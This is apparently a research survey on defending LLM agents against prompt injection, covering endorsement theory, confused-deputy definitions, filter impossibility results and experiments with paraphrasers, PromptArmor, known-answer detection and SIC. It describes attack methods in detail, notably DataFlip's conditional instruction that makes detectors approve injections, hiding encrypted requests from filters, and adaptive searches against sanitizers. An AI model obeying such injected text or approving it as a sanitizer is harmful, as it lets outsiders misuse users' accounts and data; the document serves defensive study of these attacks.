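Information-flow researchers have proposed conditions on endorsement itself. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic introduce a command `endorse(e, ℓ)`, which returns the value of `e` unchanged but gives it the more trusted label `ℓ`. A programmer who uses it states that untrusted code may affect the value but "the real security policy is insensitive to the value". Their security analysis lets `endorse` return any value. They prove that if a program passes their type checker, attackers cannot control what secret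 information it releases, except through endorsed values.

The checker accepts `v := endorse(e, ℓ)` only if three requirements hold:

- The label of `e` is untrusted and `ℓ` is trusted.
- The two labels have the same level of secrecy.
- Both `ℓ` and the label of the current position in the program may flow to `v`.

If `v` is a trusted variable, the last requirement means that the decision to endorse must not depend on untrusted data. The attacker's code is also not allowed to use `endorse`.

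Myers and colleagues illustrate the requirement about the decision with a program along these lines, in which the attacker controls `x` and `z`, and `w` is secret:

`if x then y := endorse(z) else skip;`

`if y then v := declassify(w) else skip`

The attacker can use `x` to decide whether the endorsement happens. That affects `y`, which in turn affects the release of the secret. The type checker rejects the program.

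It would also reject the most natural way to write a judging sanitizer:

`if judge(mail) then clean := endorse(mail) else skip`

The decision depends on the untrusted email, and would do so even if `judge` only counted characters. But a programmer can satisfy the rule by endorsing the email first and testing the endorsed copy. Myers and colleagues do this in a program for changing passwords, which endorses the old and new passwords that a user types, checks the old one, and stores the new one only if the check succeeds. They assume that checking the old password gives enough assurance. Doing the same with a sanitizer would satisfy the type checker, but security would then depend entirely on `judge`.

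The ban on endorsement by the attacker's code seems more informative. In their language, the attacker's code occupies marked gaps in the program, so anyone can check whether it contains `endorse`. A language model has no such boundary between code and data. If the sanitizer follows instructions in the email, the email is in effect code that runs with permission to endorse, which the ban forbids. If the sanitizer only assesses the email, it doesn't violate the ban. So the same sanitizer may comply on one email and not on the next, and nobody can tell which by reading the program.

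It is easier to check whether every possible value would be acceptable. Myers and colleagues give the example of the game Battleship, where a program may endorse the opponent's choice of square because any move is acceptable. An agent could similarly endorse a choice between three meeting rooms if the user would be happy with any of them. A sanitized email doesn't meet this standard, because if the sanitizer can output any text, it can output a request to pay the attacker. A verdict doesn't meet it either, because the sanitizer could return "clean" for an email that contains an injection.

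This standard may be too strict for ordinary programs, which often check an input and then trust it. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) say that treating endorsed values as arbitrary is somewhat ad hoc, and they give a formal account of endorsement after a check. In one of their examples, a service keeps new data secret until an embargo ends, but it relies on the requester to state the time of the request. A requester could get the data early by giving a false time, which the service can prevent by checking that the stated time is in the past before endorsing it. Askarov and Myers consider such an endorsement justifiable provided the program has "properly sanitized" the input.

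In that example, the program sanitizes its input by comparing two times, and no request time can make it compare them incorrectly, whereas an email could make a model assess it incorrectly. The dispute over a self-sanitizing model is about whether it meets the proviso that the program has properly sanitized its input.

### Endorsing only what the author could read

*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) adds a secrecy condition called transparent endorsement, which allows information to be endorsed only if its authors could read it. The paper's type rule also requires the endorsement to occur in a trusted context.

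They show the need for this with a password checker that labels the user's guess as secret. Malicious code can then pass the stored password to the checker as the guess. The checker endorses it, finds that it matches, and admits someone who does not know the password. In another example, Bob wins a sealed-bid auction by submitting Alice's bid plus one, although he cannot read her bid. In both cases, the program endorses a value that its supposed author could not have seen.

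In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) restate the condition as a requirement that a program endorse a value only if whoever supplies it can already read it. They object that earlier formal definitions depend on recording each endorsement as an event while the program runs, and need a complicated clause to exclude attackers who do not use their full power. Their replacement for the combined condition on secrets and trust compares an attacker who can alter data as a function of secrets it cannot see, as Bob does, with one who cannot. The program is secure if the first attacker has no advantage over the second.

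A sanitizer that sees only an email from an outsider endorses transparently, because the outsider can read what they wrote. This is true even when the sanitizer endorses an injection, since transparency does not depend on whether the text is harmful.

The condition matters if the sanitizer also sees the user's request or other messages, which may help it decide which parts of the email belong to the task. But when it rewrites the email, it could copy private details into text that supposedly came from the outsider. Even deletions could depend on those details, for example if the sanitizer chose which link to keep based on something in the user's inbox.

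Kanniwadi and Myers also prove a result that supports concentrating on the sanitizer. If a program passes their type checker, a weaker attacker who interacts with it only where it endorses data or releases secrets could achieve anything a stronger attacker could. Reviewers can therefore focus on those places. If an agent's ordinary code passed the type checker and its only endorsement was the sanitizer's, nearly all of the review would concern one call to a language model, which the proof does not help reviewers assess.

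### A dispute over the term

Recent papers disagree about whether prompt injection involves a confused deputy. The narrow definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* requires a request from someone who lacks the privilege the deputy uses. It defines a request as a message between the programs that carry out the steps of a task. An outsider whose email sits in an inbox does not obviously send the agent such a request. The user does, but a user who asks the agent to pay a bill has permission to make payments from the account.

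*Proof-of-Continuity* proposes a safeguard and proves that, in its model, no later step can use a privilege that was absent at the start. If the user's request includes the privilege to pay from the account, the theorem does not rule out a payment to the attacker. To rule it out, the privilege would have to specify the recipient, but the agent may have to read the email to find the recipient.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, use a much broader definition, which requires only that injected content manipulate an agent into using its legitimate authority toward the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." This clearly covers the payment, and would also cover a sanitizer manipulated by an email into endorsing an injection. Dantuluri and Sundi have an interest in a broad definition because they work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling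 agents' access. But their main point does not depend on the term. They argue that a model should never make authorization decisions, because "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access."

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes the confused deputy as an intermediary that acts with authority the original requester may not legitimately have for the operation. It calls prompt injection a variant in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. In the case of the bill, the original requester is the user, who has the authority, so the variant does not fit the description. The review uses two graphs that help explain why. One shows who delegated authority to whom, and the other shows where content came from and where it can go. An email service appears in both, as something the agent has permission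 to use and as a source of untrusted text. The delegation graph for the attacker's payment looks normal, and the problem appears only in the content graph.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, explain more directly what has changed since Hardy. They studied an agent that automatically previews web pages, and found that text in a page's metadata could make the agent send private data to an attacker. They call this a confused deputy problem, but note that the ambiguity is about what the deputy's principal (the person or program it acts for) intended, rather than about which principal it serves, as is usual.

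The choice of definition matters mainly because of the remedies people associate with it. The broad definition seems acceptable as long as writers do not claim that capabilities prevent everything it covers.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Hardy's compiler would overwrite the billing file every time a user named it, but a language model may obey an injection on one run and ignore it on the next. Rajani and colleagues' definition compares single final values, so to cover language models it would have to compare probabilities instead. But almost any change to an email slightly changes the probability of some output, so under a strict comparison almost every email would count as influence. A useful version would need a threshold for how much influence is too much, and their definition does not allow for one.

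The attacker also doesn't name a resource, whereas the user in the original story supplied the name of the billing file. Lan and colleagues observe that an attacker who works through a model never has to specify the structure of the request, because the model chooses the tool and its arguments. With a sanitizer, the attacker has even less to specify, because the output goes to one fixed place.

The comparison is weakest when a sanitizer simply makes a mistake. Suppose an email contains an injection aimed at the acting model, and a classifier labels it clean because it resembles an ordinary invoice. The classifier misjudged the email but did not follow the attacker's instructions. If that made it a confused deputy, every spam filter that missed a message would be one too. The comparison is stronger when the email contains an instruction for the sanitizer to approve the text and the sanitizer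 complies.

The formal definition does not separate these cases, because it considers only the effect on the protected location. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* offers a definition of indirect prompt injection that can separate them. It requires that the agent follow instructions from an unauthorized source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. A sanitizer whose task is to remove injections meets both conditions if it obeys the email, but does not meet the first if it merely overlooks an injection. Applying this definition requires identifying which text the model was following. The framework assumes an ideal function that provides this information, but in practice it has to come from examining how a neural network arrived at its output.

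In an intermediate case, an attacker may reword an email until the sanitizer labels it clean, without giving the sanitizer any instruction. The attacker deliberately exploits the sanitizer's permission to endorse text, but the sanitizer isn't obeying anyone. I would not put much weight on whether this counts as a confused deputy. It seems that a self-sanitizing model is a confused deputy when it obeys the text it is supposed to check, and that it can fail just as badly when it isn't one.

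### Two checks that share a weakness

Whatever the failures are called, an attack on a self-sanitizing agent succeeds only if the sanitizer and the acting model both fail on the same email. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of attacks pass the sanitizer and that 55% would manipulate the acting model if nothing filtered them. Then 5.5% of attacks succeed if the two events are independent, and 10% succeed if every attack that passes the sanitizer also manipulates the acting model. The rate could also be lower than 5.5%, because an injection bland enough to pass the sanitizer may be too bland to affect the acting model. In the extreme case, no attack would succeed.

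The usual correlation coefficient can make strong dependence look weak. With these figures, it is only about 0.30 even when the overlap is complete, because the two events have such different frequencies. Reporting how often the acting model obeys the attacks that passed is more informative.

An adaptive attacker searches for the overlap rather than drawing attacks at random. An attacker who can run copies of both models can search in private and send the user only the email that worked. The table uses the same invented figures and assumes that the attacker tries 50 candidates with independent results.

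| Share of passing attacks that also move the acting model | One random attack succeeds | At least one of 50 candidates succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 39% |
| 55% (independence) | 5.5% | 94% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 10% | 99% |

Independence nearly halves the success rate of random attacks compared with complete overlap, but it makes very little difference against an attacker with 50 private attempts. An attacker who uses each result to improve the next candidate would presumably need fewer attempts. Reducing the overlap helps substantially only if the overlap becomes very small or the attacker cannot test candidates in advance.

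The overlap may be large when one model does both jobs, because an email that sounds to the model like the user speaking may also sound that way in the sanitizer's context. But the sanitizer has different instructions, which warn it to expect an attack. Only experiments that target both models at once can show which effect is stronger.

### How strong the sanitizer should be

A developer could try to reduce the overlap by choosing a much simpler sanitizer, such as a small classifier that cannot follow instructions and so cannot obey the email. But the classifier may also fail to recognize an instruction that the acting model can follow, such as one written in a rare language or a simple code. A sanitizer as capable as the acting model could decode the instruction, but might then follow it.

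Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem about the weak side of this trade-off. They consider a filter that reads prompts before a language model does and tries to reject those that lead to harmful output. The filter may query the model during training but doesn't have full access to its internals. Informally, if time-lock puzzles exist, then for any generator of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there are an adversarial generator of about the same speed and a language model with two properties. The adversarial prompts can induce harmful output from the model, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent ones.

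A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The version they use asks for the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2^*t* is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two primes. A solver who does not know the primes has to do *t* squarings in sequence, starting from *r*. With *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, ten squarings give the remainder 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large *t*, this shortcut is still fast, but the repeated squaring can take as long as the puzzle's maker wants.

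The attacker hides a harmful request in an innocent-looking prompt in three steps:

1. Encrypt the request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution.
2. Combine the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that looks random.
3. Run the generator of innocent prompts, using this string in place of its usual random choices.

The result reads like any other prompt from that generator. The language model in the proof has access to the generator, so it can recover the bits from the text. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs in much less time cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

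Ball and colleagues prove related results for stronger filters. Any polynomial-time filter fails if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or if the model holds the private key for a public key the attacker can use. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker. Another theorem covers filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them. It assumes that generated text can carry a watermark (a hidden mark) that survives the permitted edits. A sanitizer that deletes a few words might fall under this theorem, while one that rewrites the whole text could destroy the hidden request.

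These theorems concern harmful output in general, not prompt injection specifically, although the structure is similar, since in both cases a filter reads a text before a model acts on it. They show that some model defeats the filters, but Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Still, the theorems do not estimate how often a filter would fail with an ordinary model that was not built to decode hidden requests.

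The main theorem does not cover self-sanitization because it requires the filter to be significantly faster than the model, and when a model checks its own input, the two run at the same speed. The results for stronger filters would apply only if the acting model cooperated with the attacker, which it usually doesn't in prompt injection.

Ball and colleagues offer an argument rather than a theorem about filters as powerful as the model. They ask how anyone would align such a filter, and why one would not use it in place of the untrusted model. The second question has less force for prompt injection, where the danger comes from what the model reads rather than from the model itself. The same model could be more reliable with a narrow checking task and no tools than with a long history and access to a bank account. The first question is harder to answer, because a sanitizer that can understand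 every instruction in the email must also be kept from following them.

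## Experiments with fixed attacks: rewriting and removing injected text

The first sanitizers built from language models paraphrased everything the acting model was about to read, without trying to recognise attacks, in the hope that harmless text would keep its meaning and attacks would stop working. Researchers later had models find and remove the injected text, and one such defence, PromptArmor, has produced the best evidence that a model can protect itself. Nearly all of these experiments used fixed attacks, written beforehand and not adjusted to the defence.

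### Paraphrasing, from jailbreaks to injections

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested paraphrasing against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. An optimiser searched for 20 tokens, usually gibberish, that would stop the model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the whole prompt before the target model received it. On Guanaco-7B, a small open-weight model, attack success fell from 96% to 33%. The model complied with 31% of the harmful requests even without the gibberish, so paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect.

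Paraphrasing worked against the gibberish because the gibberish depends on its exact tokens, which a paraphraser is unlikely to reproduce. This doesn't carry over to prompt injections in plain prose, which depend on their meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. If an email contains a request for the agent to send money to a certain account, an accurate paraphrase will contain the same request.

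Jain and colleagues also warn that paraphrasing can make a model's answers worse, so they suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged. Their detector measured how improbable a text was according to a language model. It caught nearly all the gibberish but also flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. Rejecting that many ordinary prompts would be untenable, but users will usually still get a decent answer if their harmless prompts are paraphrased.

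In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) compared ten defences against five prompt injection attacks, using ten models and seven tasks. They argue that paraphrasing may break up the sequence used in many injections, which first make the user's task look finished or cancelled, then give a new instruction and the data for it. However, defences that change the prompt or the data, including paraphrasing, stopped too few attacks, seriously damaged the user's task when there was no attack, or both.

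### A paraphraser that returned the wrong text

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues later tried the same defence with GPT-4o as the paraphraser in *From Insight to Exploit* (2025). The acting model had to decide whether texts were spam, hateful, toxic or false, and the injection was meant to make it choose the wrong label. With the prompt Liu and colleagues had recommended, GPT-4o paraphrased nothing and consistently returned a single sentence about training information that ended in October 2023.

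Sultana and colleagues do not explain why this happened. They replaced the prompt with a one-line instruction in the system message, put the text to be paraphrased in the user message, and got proper paraphrases. The fault was easy to spot because the output was always the same. But a researcher who counted only successful injections would have given the broken version a perfect score, because it discarded the whole text, including any injection.

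The repaired version had mixed results. Among injections that had fooled Llama-3-70B, paraphrasing restored the correct label for 89% of those in one spam dataset, 54% in another, 55% in false political statements, 36% in toxic comments and 9% in hateful tweets. The 9% may understate how often paraphrasing removed the injection. Sultana and colleagues observe that models often neutralise hateful text when they paraphrase it, so the paraphraser may have removed the hateful content too, leading the acting model to label the tweet as harmless.

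### Paraphrasing for agents

These tests involved labels rather than tools. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 40 tasks for command-line agents, with 56 attacks hidden in places such as files, settings and program output. About 20% of attacks succeeded across 19 undefended models. To compare defences, they ran five models on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. Without a defence, 58.2% of these attacks succeeded. Because the tasks were chosen for vulnerability, these results are not estimates for the whole benchmark.

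In the paraphrasing defence, the acting model itself rewrote the natural-language text it was about to read. Its instructions were to remove commands, keep the facts, and copy code, file paths and numbers exactly. Average attack success fell by 16.3 percentage points, to about 42%, but rose by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B. Paraphrasing showed no benefit for these two models, though the increases may not be real. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on only seven of the ten tasks for both models, so the comparison with the undefended runs is uneven. The language model that judged success also made a fair number of mistakes when they checked it against human annotators.

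The rule that the paraphraser must copy code exactly seems a likely weakness, because the harmful part of an injection on a command line is often a command or a file path. A neutral tone might even help the attacker, since an order to loosen a file's permissions could become a statement that the project needs looser permissions. In runs without a defense, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions for prerequisites of the user's task. They did not test whether paraphrasing makes this more common.

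Two defences that don't involve rewriting worked better. Instructing the acting model to follow only the user's task, with a reminder after everything it read, reduced attack success to 14.3%. Putting labelled delimiters around each piece of untrusted text lowered attack success by 32.5 percentage points. Under attack, the strict instructions raised Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42.4 points but lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 16.9 points.

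### How PromptArmor removes an injection

PromptArmor asks a guard model to check whether a tool result contains an injection and, if so, to quote it. Ordinary code then searches the tool result for the quotation and deletes what it finds. Shi and colleagues noticed that the guard often gets spaces or punctuation slightly wrong, so an exact search would fail. Their code therefore looks only for the quotation's words, in the same order, with any characters in between. If the original has "Kind regards, – Anna" and the guard quotes "Kind regards Anna", the code still finds the passage.

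The acting model therefore never reads anything the guard wrote. Suppose an injection takes control of the guard and makes it produce a new request for payment. The code would search the email for that request, find no match and delete nothing. The original injection would still reach the acting model, but the guard could not make it more persuasive or make it look like cleaned text. A hijacked sanitizer that returns its own version of the email could do both.

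The matching could also fail if the guard changes a single word of the quotation, because the search would then find nothing and the injection would stay in the text even though the guard recognised it. If the guard quotes only a few common words, the search may match them to words that are far apart, and the code could delete harmless sentences between them.

### The same model as guard and acting model

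In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was both the guard and the acting model. Shi and colleagues ran all 629 AgentDojo cases with four phrasings of each injection, and counted an attack as successful if any of the four worked. PromptArmor reduced the number of successful attacks from 343 (54.53%) to zero. The agent also completed more of the users' tasks under attack than it did without the defence, because the code removed the injection and the agent could still use the rest of the tool result.

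The table gives their results for several guards, all with GPT-4.1 as the acting model, and for a ProtectAI classifier that cannot follow instructions.

| Guard | Clean results flagged | Contaminated results missed | User tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64.27% | 54.53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 72.02% | 0.00% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 68.68% | 0.47% |
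| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 76.35% | 0.08% |
| GPT-3.5, with a definition of prompt injection | 11.24% | 15.74% | 51.35% | 6.84% |
| GPT-3.5, without the definition | 0.06% | 60.24% | 70.07% | 34.50% |
| ProtectAI classifier | 28.41% | 22.03% | 29.73% | 18.92% |

This is the strongest evidence against the view that a self-sanitizing model must fail wherever the acting model fails. GPT-4.1 obeyed at least one phrasing in more than half of the cases when it was the acting model, but recognised nearly every injection when it was the guard. The model and the attacks were the same, so the difference must come from giving the guard a separate call with a single question about the text. When Shi and colleagues only put delimiters around the tool results, leaving the acting model to judge them in its usual context, attack success fell only from 54.53% to 51.51%.

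Shi and colleagues say this corrects a common belief, which they attribute partly to Liu and colleagues, that simply prompting an ordinary model does not work as a defence against injections. They think earlier studies used weaker models and careless prompts. The results for GPT-3.5 support both points. GPT-3.5 could not define "prompt injection" when asked, and adding a definition reduced the share of injections it missed from 60% to 16%. But the definition also made it flag far more clean text, and the agent then completed fewer tasks than with no defence.

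Sultana and colleagues also found that the guard's accuracy depends heavily on its prompt. With a detection prompt from earlier work, the guard flagged 92% of the clean texts in a set of SMS spam, apparently because the prompt was about dangerous content in general. With a plain question about prompt injection, it flagged none of the clean texts and still caught every injection.

The guard's size matters too. Shi and colleagues tested three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results without reasoning and missed 76% of injections with it. The 8-billion-parameter version missed 27% of injections without reasoning and 16% with it, and the 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors either way. There is no sign here that a more capable guard obeys injections more often because it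 understands them better.

AgentDojo was public before GPT-4.1 came out, so the guard might have seen the test cases in training. To check, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each text and compared its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were similar enough to count as memorised. Word-for-word recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, but GPT-4.1 could still have learned the general style of the four phrasings, which are well known in the research literature.

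### An automated search for better attacks

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues generated attacks with AgentVigil instead of using fixed ones. AgentVigil repeatedly varies attack templates and keeps those that succeed most often and on the most tasks. The researchers ran it once against the undefended agent and once against the agent with PromptArmor, then tested the five best templates from each run.

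The templates from the first search succeeded in 70.48% of cases against the undefended agent and in none against PromptArmor. Templates from the second search succeeded in 0.34% of cases against PromptArmor. Shi and colleagues conclude that the defence is robust to this kind of adaptive attack.

Their other figures suggest that the second search was not a hard test. The guard missed 2.26% of its templates, compared with 4.86% of those from the first search, which was not run against PromptArmor. The second search's templates were also much weaker against the undefended agent, succeeding in only 36.99% of cases. A search that learns from successes learns little when almost every attempt fails, because it cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. This program's failure to find a way around PromptArmor is therefore weaker evidence of the guard's robustness than a failed search by an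 attacker who could see the guard's answers.

### PromptArmor on a different set of injections

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) tested PromptArmor in a setting without tools. Developers sometimes train models on questions and answers that a model generated from a document. If the document contains an instruction, the model may follow it while answering, and the distorted answer becomes training data. The researchers put 17 types of instruction into passages from three document collections. Some told the model to refuse, some to include a fixed phrase, and others to use a certain format or avoid a certain kind of answer. Six open-weight models then generated questions and answers from the passages.

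Without a defence, the models followed the instruction in 87.7% of answers on average. PromptArmor reduced this only to 66.3%. A ProtectAI classifier reduced it to 22.0%, and a simple filter that deleted sentences with suspicious keywords or patterns reduced it to 12.6%. But on AgentDojo, PromptArmor had done far better than a ProtectAI classifier when GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or o4-mini was the guard.

Alimaskina and colleagues do not name the guard they used for PromptArmor, so a weak guard could be part of the explanation. Each model may have guarded itself, since the share of clean text PromptArmor kept varied from 96.8% to 100% with the model generating the answers, while the two simpler filters kept the same share whichever model was used. If so, Qwen3-32B, which made almost no errors as a guard on AgentDojo, reduced its own compliance only from 92.4% to 80.3%.

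The kind of injection probably also matters. PromptArmor had particular trouble with instructions to answer in the JSON data format, to end with a fixed phrase, or to give the phrase and then a real answer. None of these looks malicious, and a legitimate document might contain something similar. AgentDojo's injections, by contrast, are instructions to do things like send money to strangers. Shi and colleagues also say that a guard can recognise a less obvious injection by comparing it with the user's request. PromptArmor couldn't do that here, because it filtered the text before there was a user request.

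The keyword filter's success also calls for some caution, because the same team chose both the injections and the keywords. The team notes that the filter is most reliable on straightforward commands. It did worse when an instruction was spread over several lines, not all of which matched the keywords. An attacker who knew the keywords could presumably avoid them.

### What a fixed set of attacks can establish

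A test with fixed attacks estimates an average. Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that attack text *a* succeeds against a defence. If the test contains *n* texts, it estimates

(*s*(*a*₁) + … + *s*(*aₙ*)) / *n*.

An attacker cares about the largest value of *s*(*a*) among all the texts they could write, which can be much higher than the average. If a defence always stops 999 of 1,000 texts and never stops the other one, the average is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that text will succeed every time.

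The average is still useful because many attackers will copy known wording, and a defence that stops it protects against them. Fixed tests also measure how many false alarms and unfinished tasks a defence causes, and they are easy enough to repeat for each new model. Only a bad result is conclusive, because a defence that fails against texts written without it in mind will also fail against an attacker who can choose those texts or better ones.

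Even as an average, zero successes in 629 cases is less precise than it looks, because many of the cases repeat the same injections. The result would put the true success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence if the cases were independent random draws from some population of attacks. AgentDojo's 144 banking cases, for example, pair 16 user tasks with only nine attacker's goals. With four phrasings, the guard saw about 36 different injections there, repeated many times in different contexts. A guard that recognises an injection once will probably recognise it again, so the repetitions add little information about new injections.

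It is also unclear which attacks the average represents. No attacks succeeded against PromptArmor on one fixed set, but a majority did on another, and neither set is a sample of what real attackers send. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should vary both the user's task and the injected one, add adaptive attacks, and check that the model keeps its general abilities. When they did this, existing defences performed worse than their developers had reported. Three of these researchers also helped develop PromptArmor. *PIArena* (2026) similarly finds that most benchmarks lack features needed to test defences comprehensively.

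An input filter can miss attacks with unfamiliar wording even when nobody designed them to evade it. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, combined an input filter, labels for the source of each text, and a check on the chatbot's answers. They found that 12 of the 32 attacks that still succeeded in their test had got past the input filter because their phrasing was new to it, although the test attacks came from the same collection as the filter's training examples. An attacker who knows the defence can search for such phrasings deliberately, as later researchers did with PromptArmor.

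## Experiments in which the attacker targets the sanitizer

An attacker who knows that a sanitizer will read an email has to get the text past the sanitizer and still influence the acting model. When researchers gave attackers this knowledge, most sanitizers did much worse than they had against fixed attacks. For example, PromptArmor stopped every fixed attack in its developers' main experiment, but 93% of attacks succeeded against it in a later test.

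These attacks can succeed in three ways. The sanitizer may obey the text, for example by approving an email because it contains an instruction to do so. It may misjudge the text and pass on an instruction that reads like a normal part of the message. Or it may correctly remove every instruction, but the remaining facts may still mislead the acting model. Each failure needs a different remedy, and only the first is clearly a confused deputy problem.

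### A secret key within the attacker's reach

Known-answer detection is meant to detect prompt injections by using a model's tendency to follow them. Before the acting model reads an email, a program picks a random key, such as a string of seven letters, and tells a detector model to repeat the key and ignore the email that follows. If the detector repeats the key, the program labels the email clean. If the key is missing, the program labels the email contaminated, on the assumption that the detector followed an injection instead.

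Choudhary and colleagues reduce the idea to two axioms about what the detector does with a contaminated email:

1. It does not follow the instruction to repeat the key, so it does not output the key.
2. It follows the injected instruction and outputs whatever that instruction asks for.

Both can hold only if following the injection produces something other than the key. An attacker can violate this condition without guessing the key, because the key is in the same context as the email and an injection can have the detector copy it out. The scheme's designers assumed the condition would hold because an attacker cannot guess a random key.

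Choudhary and colleagues exploited this weakness with DataFlip, a conditional instruction. A model that has been told to repeat a key should return it, and any other model should carry out the attacker's task. The detector therefore returns the key, which marks the email as clean, and the acting model, which has no key to repeat, carries out the attacker's task.

The probability that the detector misses an injection is

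ε₁ + ε₂ · *I*,

where ε₁ is the probability that the detector follows the instruction to repeat the key despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injection. *I* is 1 if following the injection produces the key and 0 if it does not. For ordinary injections *I* is 0, so a defender only has to reduce ε₁. DataFlip makes *I* equal to 1. If the detector always follows one of the two instructions, ε₁ and ε₂ add up to 1 and every DataFlip attack gets through. Training can then only shift probability from one term to the other.

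This attack is the closest to Hardy's story of any in these experiments. The attacker refers to something it cannot access, and a program that has access uses it on the attacker's behalf.

### Training a detector to be suggestible

DataSentinel, a known-answer detector from 2025, is a version of the small model Mistral-7B trained to follow injections more readily. This training lowers ε₁ but raises ε₂. The detector caught almost every fixed attack.

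Choudhary and colleagues tested whether DataSentinel obeyed DataFlip by using 500 random keys and an injection that asked for the key followed by a signature word. A detector that overlooked the injection and followed only its original instructions would return the key alone. In 94.8% of cases the output contained both the key and the signature word, so the detector was almost certainly obeying the injection.

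They then ran the full attack with seven kinds of injected task and four acting models. DataSentinel detected between 1.33% and 12.67% of the attacks for six of the tasks. For the seventh, summarisation, it detected 53.5%, probably because its developers had used summarisation in training. The attack did best when it made Claude 4 Sonnet do sentiment analysis, scoring 88.8% with the detector in place and 93.8% without it.

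The next table compares DataSentinel with the untrained model, giving the range across the seven tasks.

| | Untrained Mistral-7B | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged | 79–100% | 0–1% |
| Fixed attacks missed | 0.8–8.5% | 0% |
| DataFlip attacks missed | 4.5–11.7% | 46.5–98.7% |

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the training made the detector less robust. The untrained model did miss fewer attacks, but that was because it flagged nearly everything, since it usually failed to repeat the key even when the text was clean. Training made the model follow instructions reliably enough for the detector to be useful, but also made it easy for an attacker to turn the detector off.

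Choudhary and colleagues doubt that small repairs would help. Developers could train the detector on DataFlip, but an attacker can express the same condition in many ways. Hiding the wording of the detection instruction would not help much, because an attacker can still write an injection that depends on whether the request has a fixed answer or is about the email. They recommend a detector that doesn't have to follow injections, which in practice means asking a model directly whether the text contains one. Their test was generous to the attacker in one respect. The contaminated texts contained no ordinary content, so a person who opened such an email would probably notice something was wrong.

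### A planted order that should disappear

Soft Instruction Control (SIC), a defence that Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) present in *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, also plants text in the sanitizer's input. But here the planted text should disappear:

1. A program adds a harmless order, about cleaning windows, to the end of the tool result.
2. A model masks, rephrases or removes every order in the combined text.
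3. If the planted order has survived word for word, the program assumes that an attack disabled the rewriter, and it stops the agent.
4. A model checks the new text for remaining instructions, either as a whole or also in pieces. If it finds any, the program stops the agent. Otherwise the acting model reads the text.

An injection that tells the rewriter to change nothing will usually leave the planted instruction in place too, which reveals the attack. This makes SIC harder to disable than known-answer detection. But if an injection made the rewriter remove the planted instruction and write something new for the attacker, the text would pass this test, and the last check would be the only protection left.

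That check is weak by itself. When Walter and colleagues attacked only this check with an automated rephrasing method, 99% of the attacks in a synthetic test got past it. Checking the text in pieces reduced this to 25–35%. But many of the texts that passed no longer worked as instructions after rewriting, and only four attacks succeeded across the 144 banking cases in AgentDojo.

SIC stopped all the fixed attacks in tests with four acting models. It also made the agent less useful, and GPT-4o completed only about 56% of user tasks when there was no attack. One cause, as in the rental bill example, is that some models no longer make a payment if the sanitizer changes the request to pay into a statement that payment is possible.

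### Orders, workflows and values

Walter and colleagues also tested SIC with a much stronger attack that Nasr, Sitawarin and colleagues developed for *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The attack is a genetic algorithm in which a language model repeatedly writes variations of attack texts, building on the more successful ones. The attacker knows the whole system, including its defences, and searches separately for each test case. Three of SIC's five developers also worked on this attack, so they probably used it competently.

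On a subset of AgentDojo, the search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 15% with SIC. A typical successful attack took 126 queries against SIC, compared with 58 against the undefended agent. This is one of the best results for any sanitizer against a strong search, but an attacker who can make a few hundred queries still has a reasonable chance of success.

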